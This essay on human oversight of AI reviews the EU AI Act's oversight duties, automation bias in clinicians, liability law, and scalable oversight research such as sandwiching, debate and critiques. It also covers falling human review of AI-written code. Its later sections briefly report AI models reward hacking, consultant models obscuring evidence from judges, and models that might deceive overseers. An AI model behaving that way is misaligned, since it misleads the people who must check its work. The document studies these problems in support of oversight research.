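The evidence casts doubt on whether clinicians will override the system in the right cases, not on whether they can have the power to do so. A hospital can easily grant that power, and participants in almost every experiment had it. Article 14(4) does not specify how often an overseer should override correctly, so a system could satisfy this part of the list even if its users accepted most of its errors.

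Stopping the system is mainly an engineering matter of whether the button works. Budzyń and colleagues reported a fall in adenoma detection, which is a reason to check clinicians' unaided skill as well, but the Act requires only that overseers be competent.

Monitoring for anomalies looks unrealistic only if the treating clinician has to do it, and Article 14 does not require that. A hospital could have the endocrinologist handle individual nodules and assign the monitoring to an analyst who sees results for thousands of patients. This would fit the evidence better than expecting one person to do both in a ten-minute appointment.

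### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must record who they were.

A second official will stop some false matches that the first accepts, but will also reject some true ones. This is worthwhile if acting on a false match does more harm than missing a true one. A close lookalike may still fool both officials, but separate verification prevents the second from just following the first.

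However, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the second check where an error would be especially harmful. The Act has no such rule for medical devices.

### Who can prevent automation bias

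Before the Act became law, the European Parliament issued an opinion warning that people may trust AI more than their own judgement and miss chances to practise their skills. It also said that a human in the loop would not always be a workable corrective. Laux and Ruschemeier, who quote the opinion, find little of this reasoning in the final text, which defines automation bias in half a sentence. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

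Their main objection is that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of automation bias, even though the deployer controls some of its causes. The provider controls the system's design, interface and instructions, which can all reduce or worsen the bias. But psychologists also attribute automation bias to workload, fatigue, training and accountability, which the deployer controls. For example, the thyroid company can print a warning in the manual and colour the uncertain flags differently, but it can't stop the hospital from halving the length of appointments.

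Laux and Ruschemeier trace this mismatch to EU product safety law, which places most duties on a product's maker. They argue that courts could read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that the "necessary competence, training and authority" in Article 26 would include awareness of automation bias. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention the bias, so a hospital could argue that it has no such duty.

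#### Proving it

Even when it is clear who was responsible, one bad decision rarely proves automation bias. The effect was large in Taib and colleagues' mammogram experiment, but readers working alone would probably still have missed about half of the cancers they overlooked with the AI. Nothing about a single missed cancer shows whether the reader would have found it without the AI.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect that courts will have to rely on experts to review the conditions of oversight. An expert could check what the hospital told its staff about automation bias, or look at time stamps. If the endocrinologist approved 40 flags in two minutes, she can't have examined the nodules again. Re-running the oversight process as an experiment would give better evidence, but they think it would usually cost too much.

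A standard psychological test for automation bias might eventually make the bias easier to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier are cautious because psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts what people do. A hospital could measure clinicians' behaviour directly by planting errors in the AI's output. But the results would describe a department's habits, and a patient's lawyer would still have to show that those habits affected a particular decision.

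#### Awareness and effectiveness

Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. Laux and Ruschemeier take this to mean that a provider has to assess whether its measures work, and that failing to do so could lead to a substantial fine. On their reading, a provider can't meet the awareness duty just by notifying people in a paragraph of the manual.

The AI-literacy trial, in which planted errors still misled trained physicians, supports their distinction. Awareness is also too narrow a goal. For example, giving a radiologist fewer images per hour, or having her read them before she sees the AI's marks, could reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it.

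Article 14 does not address people who trust an AI too little. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred human mistakes to mistakes that come from handing decisions to a machine. The omission could give providers a reason to encourage clinicians to override the AI, for instance by attaching expressions of doubt to every answer. The provider would then have better evidence of compliance, but the hospital and its patients would be worse off when clinicians changed correct answers.

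Complying with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act may not establish that a person made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a bank's decision rested decisively on the automated score, even though a person at the bank formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even when the provider and deployer have met all their oversight duties. A reviewer who approves nearly everything might therefore count as a human overseer under the AI Act without preventing the decision from being treated as solely automated under the GDPR.

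### What a standard could add

Providers will rely heavily on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. If the standard required only a warning about automation bias, a provider could rely largely on that warning to show compliance.

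Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with evidence on what causes and reduces over-reliance. They say this reference should also cover other biases, such as algorithm aversion. They describe testing each oversight arrangement empirically as a possible gold standard, but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost on every high-risk system. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest a checklist that psychologists have verified.

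A research clause would keep standards from going out of date, but researchers do not yet know whether AI training raises clinicians' catch rates, or whether deciding before seeing the AI's answer helps when the AI is wrong. A provider could truthfully report that the research is uncertain and continue as before. The clause would have more force if it also required providers to publish the catch rate and the false override rate from a test with typical users. The test would cost money, but makers of medical AI already run reader studies, and adding known errors to one would be a modest extra step.

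The standards European bodies have been working on are late, including one that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it gave the delay in standards and guidance as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

The Commission must publish guidelines for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, by 1 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, calls for these guidelines to explain how companies can combine the Act's risk and quality management with their existing procedures. Such guidance reduces paperwork but has little to do with whether reviewers catch errors. The Act also provides for guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and those would be a better place to explain what effective oversight involves.

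### The law after the 2026 amendments

The amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, did not change Articles 14 and 26 but delayed their application. Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and some public services, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in regulated products, including medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Act's oversight duties therefore do not yet apply to hospitals that use AI today.

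A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This exemption is meant to avoid disruption, but it could discourage companies from redesigning interfaces that mislead clinicians.

The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of AI previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. Hospitals must still assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence and training, so the change matters most for other AI tools.

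Medical devices remain under the Act's main regime, though they came close to leaving it. Industry associations wanted the device regulations to be the only route to compliance, and the European Parliament proposed a change in that direction, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The final compromise rejected that change. An AI tool that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is still high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Taylor Wessing expects this to include the vast majority of AI-enabled devices. Functions that only add convenience or efficiency no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger someone.

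These duties could still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act. Those articles include Article 14 but not Article 26, so a thyroid company might one day follow the device rules on oversight instead of Article 14, while the hospital would still have to assign competent people under Article 26.

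A Commission proposal of December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would go further. Taylor Wessing reports that it would make the device rules the primary framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The 2026 amendments already moved industrial machinery to the part of the Act in which sector law takes over, and the Commission must now copy the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into the machinery rules. The list of provisions to copy does not include Article 26. If medical devices followed the same path with the same list, the company would keep its duty to make oversight possible, but the hospital would lose its explicit duty under the Act to assign capable people to do it. Because so many causes of automation bias lie with the hospital, this would worsen the mismatch that Laux and Ruschemeier describe.

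### Software that a professional can review

US law treats the possibility of human review as a reason not to regulate some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines. It must offer recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that person review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

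The thyroid tool could not qualify because it analyses ultrasound images. AI for mammography and colonoscopy also analyses images, so it could not qualify either. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests possible diagnoses might qualify.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took automation bias into account when it interpreted these conditions. In its 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA warned that people are more likely to over-rely on a single answer than on a list of options, and that the bias increases in emergencies because users have too little time to consider other information. It therefore excluded software from the exemption if the software gave one specific answer or supported urgent decisions.

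The concern about urgency is consistent with the effect of the ten-second limit in Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment. The preference for lists has less support. The list of five diagnoses did worst in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, so a list is not a dependable remedy.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. It said it would not enforce device requirements for such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions. It still considered urgent decisions poorly suited to the exemption, because the professional has little time to review the basis of the advice.

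The exemption depends on whether the professional *can* review the basis of a recommendation. The experiments show that professionals who can review it may not do so, and may miss errors when they do. A maker could therefore qualify by providing well-sourced explanations that don't help professionals catch errors. Requiring a small test with wrong recommendations before granting the exemption would partly address this problem, but it would also make the exemption less attractive to small developers.

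The EU Act has a narrower exemption of the same kind. A stand-alone system in a sensitive field can avoid the high-risk category if, for example, it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision may still influence it through automation bias. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, without needing prior approval from an authority. It must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the documentation, so a regulator has some way to correct a provider that overestimates its users' resistance to automation bias.

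### Who takes the blame

If a legal safeguard depends on a person who can't reliably carry it out, that person may still be blamed when it fails. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator similarly absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation, even though the operator had limited control over what the technology did.

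Elish's examples include the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had to take over suddenly, lost control of the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish argues that an account that ends there leaves out the people who designed and ran a system that gave pilots little practice and then relied on them in an emergency. Bainbridge had described the same arrangement in 1983.

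Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and reached a similar conclusion about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies do harm because the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and shifts responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.

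Green proposed that institutions should bear the burden instead of individual reviewers. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. Hospitals could produce such evidence more easily than many government agencies, for example with a reader study that includes known errors.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues apply the argument to medicine in their BMJ analysis. They write that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that it cannot be a failsafe for patients. Regulators in the US and EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this makes clinicians the final guarantors of systems they did not design and often cannot inspect, while already working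 at the limits of their attention.

They also point out that much medical AI falls outside device regulation. Hospitals often build their own risk scores for emergency departments, and primary-care doctors often use general-purpose language models. The clinician may then be the only check, because no regulator has examined the tool. This is a good reason to worry about the draft replies that physicians sent to patients without correcting them.

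The claim that review shifts *legal* responsibility is harder to assess because there are few cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, has also received referrals about misuse of AI. These reports do not show whether doctors are being blamed for faults in the software.

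Developers can also be liable. The EU's revised product liability directive counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a patient harmed by a defective AI tool could claim against its maker without proving carelessness. The patient would still have to show that the tool was defective, and the maker could reply that it had instructed clinicians to check every answer.

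### Negligence and the better machine

A clinician can face a claim whichever way she decides. A patient may sue the endocrinologist for missing the cancer if she accepts a wrong all-clear, or for ignoring a warning if she overrides a correct flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* attributes the legal uncertainty to malpractice law's definition of negligence as a departure from customary care. Because only some doctors use AI, custom gives little guidance yet.

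Under English law, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper (*Bolam*, 1957). In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can find even a common practice negligent if it lacks one. The endocrinologist would therefore have a defence if responsible colleagues would also have left the nodule alone and could give a sound reason.

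It is less clear whether overriding a tool that is usually right could itself become illogical. Some legal scholars expect malpractice law to eventually require doctors to use machines that are demonstrably better at diagnosis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that better average accuracy does not create such a duty by itself. A tool that is more accurate on average may still do worse for patients like the one being treated. The doctor also often cannot see how the tool reached its answer, and approval of an AI device gives her less assurance than approval of a drug.

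Berz argues that doctors have a duty to use or follow an AI tool only when institutions have endorsed it and the doctors have meaningful information about it. They need to know before adoption how the tool performs and for whom, and they need to be able to interpret each output when it appears. These conditions would move part of the burden from individual clinicians to the people who design, approve and endorse the system.

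Berz's position protects bad overrides as well as good ones. In the earlier example of justified trust, the thyroid tool was right in about 19 of its 24 disagreements with the endocrinologist. A patient harmed by an override in one of those 19 cases might fairly ask why the law defends a judgement that is usually wrong when the two disagree. The best answer is that the law should look at the endocrinologist's reasons. The tool's record in disagreements counts against her if she overrode the flag on a hunch, but her case is no longer a typical disagreement if she examined the nodule again and found a feature that the tool is known to misread.

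Liability could also make clinicians worse reviewers. A missed cancer is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a needless biopsy, so an endocrinologist who fears being sued has a reason to accept every flag, including the wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists an increase in defensive testing as an untested hypothesis. If it is right, the threat of liability would make clinicians let through more of the false alarms they are supposed to catch.

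Patients who sue have to prove on the balance of probabilities that the doctor breached her duty and that the breach caused the harm, but the hospital or the company usually holds the evidence. Berz argues that courts can draw adverse inferences when a party fails to keep or disclose information within its control. A hospital that deleted the AI's logs could not then benefit from their absence. This gives hospitals a reason to keep the logs longer than the AI Act's minimum.

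### The case for a human decision-maker

One can accept the critics' arguments and still want a human to make the decision. Berz wants the clinician to remain the legally accountable decision-maker, partly because otherwise nobody may be accountable. An AI system is a commercial product, and if clinicians simply defer to it, design choices and commercial incentives start to determine how patients are treated. Doctors have professional duties to their patients that a software company does not.

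Many medical decisions also depend on more than a correct diagnosis. Suppose the thyroid tool correctly estimates that a nodule has a 10% chance of being cancer. One patient may want a biopsy immediately, while another, who is 85 and frail, may prefer to wait. The endocrinologist has to explain the risks and help each patient choose. She can do this well even if she could not have detected an error in the tool's estimate.

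People may also improve accuracy. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. The study combined diagnoses that people and models had reached separately, so the AI could not influence the people. It supports using clinicians' independent judgement, which is different from having them check an answer the AI has already given.

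The law could therefore keep a clinician in charge of the decision without relying on her to catch the AI's errors. She would be responsible for how she examined the patient, what she explained and whether she had a reasonable basis for her choice. The provider would be responsible for the tool's error rate, and the hospital for staffing, monitoring and evidence that its review process works. Articles 14 and 26 already include parts of this division, but they do not specify what happens when everyone has met their formal duties and errors still get through.

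## People checking AI that is more capable than they are

When an endocrinologist and an AI tool disagree about a thyroid nodule, a biopsy can show which was right. AI developers also rely on people to check AI output, and they plan to continue doing so on tasks where the AI outperforms the person checking it and nobody has an independent answer. Bainbridge raised the same difficulty about process plants in 1983. Researchers have since proposed several ways to help, but their tests with human judges have mostly used lay people choosing between two answers.

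### Ratings, approvals and scalable oversight

People's judgements shape an AI model during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the one they think is better. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the model learns to sound confident when it is wrong. A mistake that raters make consistently can affect every answer the model gives afterwards, whereas an error that the endocrinologist misses affects one patient.

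People also approve an AI's work before it takes effect, as when an engineer decides whether AI-written code goes into a product. The engineer's task is close to the endocrinologist's, and the same two rates measure how well the engineer does it.

Rating and approval both require people to tell good output from bad. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to help people judge AI output that they could not judge reliably on their own. Most of these methods use AI to make the judging easier. For example, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that in iterated amplification, the developer builds a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones.

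### Sandwiching

To test whether such a method works, researchers need to know the right answers even though the people in the experiment do not. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to do this, now called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of lay people and that of experts. Researchers choose questions that experts can answer, and on which the model does better than lay people but still makes mistakes. Lay people then try to answer them using the model and the method under test, without help from the experts. The researchers score the lay people's answers against the experts'. If the method works, the lay people should do better than the model does by itself.

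*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes an early test. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions by chatting with a model, without any special method. They did better than either people or the model working alone, on both factual questions and reading comprehension. Many reported cross-examining the model, which Bowman and colleagues suggested had helped.

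*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the conversations and proposed a less encouraging explanation. Some participants may have answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. This could explain why, on the factual questions, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended with the wrong one (5.6). In a replication the gap was wider, at 3.6 messages against 5.8.

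A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can outscore the model without being able to judge its answers. If the person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model is right on 75% of the rest, together they score 82.5%. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

The message counts do not prove that participants did this. People probably send more messages about hard questions, which they get wrong more often however they use the model. The strategy also doesn't explain the reading task, where the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy. But it is a plausible enough explanation that Bowman and colleagues' result can't show that people could evaluate the model's answers.

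### Lay judges and a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions that participants would rarely be able to answer from their own knowledge. In Study 1, 192 lay people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned the model, and then revised their probabilities. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question and were not allowed to look anything up. Participants chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, although the paper also gives the 75% accuracy as GPT-4's.

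Study 2 gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on similar topics. They saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online without using generative AI. Half also received questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI output.

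| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Study 1: participants before using the model | 55% |
| Study 1: after questioning the model | 69% |
| Study 1: after also reading arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Study 2: online research only (10 people) | 73% |
| Study 2: research and the model's answer | 74% |
| Study 2: research, the model's answer and its research questions | 73% |
| The model alone, in both studies | 75% |

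In Study 1, the two groups that questioned the model averaged 71%, significantly below the model's 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

The published counts allow an estimate of how well participants reviewed the model's answers. Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) answered it correctly. Because they averaged 71% correct overall, they must have rejected the model's answer on about 18% of the questions it got right. At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if the model were wrong more than about 32% of the time.

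The 37.5% figure overstates how well participants corrected the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the chat, although it had given the researchers the wrong one earlier. In 12 others, the participant seemed to have entered the right answer by accident, already knew it, had consulted an outside source or had learned nothing useful from the model. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the model's errors, in which participants drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from what the model told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work with a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent, or with one that deceives competently.

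Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but questioning the model left them, on average, more convinced even of its wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues measured belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$. Belief in the model's answer rose by an average of 1.51 when the answer was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% would therefore move to 82% after a right answer and to 69% after a wrong one.

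#### Arguments for both sides

Half of the participants in Study 1 first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer (1.07 log-odds, against 1.60 for the others) and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy on the questions it got right. This suggests that people became better at recognising errors and not just more suspicious, which is what a hospital would want from an aid to review.

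Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, at 73% and 69%. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so even a large increase in the share of its errors that people caught would raise overall accuracy only slightly. If the four-point gap came entirely from the model's errors, reading both arguments raised the catch rate by about 16 points. But the researchers had not planned to analyse those errors separately, so that result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

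#### Research that made people surer

In Study 2, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even in a later group who earned an extra $15 for nearly every question they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and participants may have become surer of the conclusion each time they confirmed one.

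GPT-4's suggested research questions did not help and may have made things slightly worse. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert to something useful.

The ten people who saw no AI output answered 73% of the questions correctly, about the same as everyone else. Their answers could still have been more useful for checking the model, because its output had not influenced them. If their mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4's, they would agree with it on about 62% of the questions, and the shared answer would be right 89% of the time. A developer could then have the other 38% examined more closely. This calculation is optimistic, because difficult questions mislead both people and models. The ten people's scores also ranged from 50% to 90%.

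### Critiques and debates

A person may find it easier to check a specific criticism than to find the fault herself, as with a marked spot on a medical image. In a critique method, one model produces an answer, and a second copy of that model or a different model lists the answer's possible flaws. The person checks each one and then judges the answer. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed.

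*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that larger models in that work wrote better critiques, but their own output was also harder to criticise. It is therefore unclear whether critiques will keep up with the models they examine. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models as critics of research by having them compare pairs of experimental designs, one of which contained a planted flaw. The models missed the flaw in many pairs, and they tended to reward detailed and conventional designs even when the flaw lay in those features. A person relying on such a critic could easily assume that a design is sound because the critic reported no flaw.

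In a debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the critic also has to defend its own answer. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to the same question over several rounds, and each can attack what the other has said. A judge who knows less than either copy reads the exchange and picks a winner, and during training the developer would reward the winning copy. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose, so that arguing for the truth is the best way to win. The judge then has to settle only the points in dispute instead of solving the whole problem.

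*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that a person judging a debate may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond her understanding, or that the debate may become too long to follow.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it will be right half the time. The consultant has no opponent to point out what it omits. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the human judges' mistakes in experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

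#### What the debate experiments found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results on debate. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In that setup, debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate also shows some promise in training. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that it led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted) than training on ordinary AI feedback.

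Carro and colleagues' own experiment used a much newer model than Recchia's. Its 507 lay judges assessed claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Among judges who read a debate and then reconsidered the same claim, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who had a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

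The gain from debate looks larger than it is. With two possible answers, judges could have raised their accuracy from 41.3% to about 50% by tossing a coin. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, so the true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be between 48% and 68%. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, and the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

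Combining judges may help more. When the researchers pooled judgements by voting, weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate with one another before giving a final answer added nothing.

#### Whether debate beats deferring

A method that does better than consultancy may still not be useful in practice, because real AI systems are not wrong half the time. If a model is right on 95% of the questions, a judge who accepts all its answers also scores 95%, far above any accuracy that human judges reached in these debates.

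A fairer comparison is open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which any scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues assigned their consultant its side, so their experiment did not test this.

A method can be worthwhile without improving average accuracy if it catches the errors that matter most. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges, a debate version of open consultancy made the judges more accurate when the overseen model was wrong but less accurate when it was right. Reading both arguments made Recchia's lay participants more accurate when the model was wrong, with no detectable loss of accuracy when it was right. Developers, like hospitals, therefore need to know the catch rate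 and the false override rate separately.

### When the gap widens

Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had AI models play four games (mafia, debate, finding a hidden backdoor in code, and wargames) and measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one player beats another. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, at a given gap in ratings, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but that it succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

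They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each stage more likely to succeed but require more stages, all of which have to succeed. If each stage succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of four succeeds 66% of the time.

Such a chain also requires AI overseers that can judge models stronger than themselves. Carro and colleagues found mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

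Recchia and colleagues add a caution about Engels's more encouraging debate results, in which stronger judges did better and stronger debaters did not make the judges' task harder. The difficulty of the questions stayed the same, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers. Developers want to use advanced AI on harder problems than people can solve now, and an experiment with a fixed set of questions can't show how well oversight would work on those problems.

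### Expert judges

Experts should be better than lay people at checking AI that is more capable than they are, but in the 2026 experiments with experts, the AI was less capable than experts at the task. In *EuroExec* (2026), people with relevant expertise spent more than 4,000 hours evaluating AI answers to 413 questions about business decisions. The models included Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the best models gave an acceptable answer only about half of the time, compared with more than 90% for human experts who answered the questions.

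In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts who read the same pair agreed on which report was better 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. There were only ten pairs, so the true figure may be quite different. But if experts disagree this much about research quality, a developer who trains a model on one expert's ratings may be teaching it that expert's taste.

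Neither experiment gave experts an oversight method such as debate or measured how many of a stronger model's errors they caught. The best evidence on both points still comes from studies of lay people, who may be easier to mislead than experts.

### Engineers reviewing AI-written code

Software companies already ask people to approve AI work on a very large scale. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into its products, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though the company acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. These figures are Anthropic's own and don't measure how carefully anyone checked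 the code.

Human review has become what limits Anthropic's output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a team at the company where Claude writes roughly 90% of the code. The team says that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head. An engineer without that picture can check whether a change works as described, but may not notice that it breaks an assumption elsewhere in the code.

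#### Less human review at one company

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the code, which colleagues can review before the company merges it into the product. The company roughly met the goal after ten months.

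| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. If the earlier percentages also describe early 2025, about two-thirds more pull requests received a written human comment than before. The total amount of careful human review increased, but the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

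Comments are an imperfect sign of careful review, since an engineer can read good code closely and have nothing to add. Still, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. This looks more like a shortage of time than a sudden improvement in the code.

#### What the flat revert rate shows

Developers revert a change when they undo it after merging, often because it caused a problem. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, whereas they should have risen if weaker review were letting many more serious defects into the product. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code than to open a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

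This is reassuring about obvious failures, but it does not show that reviewers catch the same share of errors as before. The share of changes that still have a serious defect after review depends on both the quality of the code and the catch rate. Suppose 10% of changes contain a serious defect and reviewers catch half of them. Then 5% of all changes get through with a defect. If better AI lowers the 10% to 6% but hurried reviewers catch only a fifth, about 5% still get through. The revert rate would look the same, even though review had become much weaker.

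Someone also has to notice a defect before the code is reverted. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is only hard to maintain may never be reverted. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability. They add that the code the company labels as AI-written may skew towards safer changes, and that a growing number of pull requests can lower the share that are reverts.

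Automated review may have caught some of the defects that people no longer looked for. According to The Decoder, Anthropic looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on its Claude website and estimated that automatic review by Claude would have stopped about a third of them. Human review and testing had already missed those bugs, so catching a third would be useful. The figure does not include how often the reviewer objected to good code, which determines how much work it creates for engineers.

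#### Other companies and public projects

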